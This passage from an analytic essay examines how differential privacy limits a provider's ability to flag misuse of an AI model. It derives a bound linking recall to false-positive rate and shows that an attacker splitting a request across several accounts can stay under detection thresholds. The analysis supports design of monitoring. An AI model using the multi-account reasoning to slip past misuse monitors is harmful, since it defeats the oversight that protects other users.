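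Now suppose the result is a flag on that person. Let D contain an attacker's history and D′ a legitimate user's history in its place, with everyone else's data unchanged. The attacker's chance of a flag can be at most 2.7 times the legitimate user's. The same limit holds for every such pair of histories, so it also holds on average:

recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

| False-positive rate per user | Highest possible recall with ε = 1 |
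|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 27% | 73% |

A provider could reach the last row with a perfect classifier by randomly reversing each decision with 27% probability. The provider would then flag about 270,000 of every million legitimate users. If 1 user in 100,000 were harmful, at most about 1 flag in 37,000 would be correct, whatever recall the provider chose.

A better classifier cannot get around this limit, because the randomness has to hide which history the user has. Weakening the guarantee allows more accurate detection, but only by giving up the privacy. For a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε would have to be at least ln 90, or about 4.5. For half of all flags in the example to be correct, ε would have to be about 11.5, which allows one person's history to make a flag about 100,000 times as likely.

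A useful flag has to reveal something about the person it concerns, so strong differential privacy is the wrong requirement for the flag. A provider could instead let the monitor use that person's own history freely and apply differential privacy to everyone else's. In the underwater robot example, the angler's question could then make a refusal of the farmer's pump question at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, and all three strangers' questions together could make it at most e^3 (about 20) times as likely.

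That would protect the farmer fairly well, but it would also protect an attacker with four accounts. If the fourth account's request alone had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, the other three accounts could raise that chance to at most about 1%. With 20 accounts, the limit would be too loose to matter. This form of privacy therefore lets a provider catch large campaigns, but it protects a small attack almost as well as it protects a few strangers whose questions happen to fit together.
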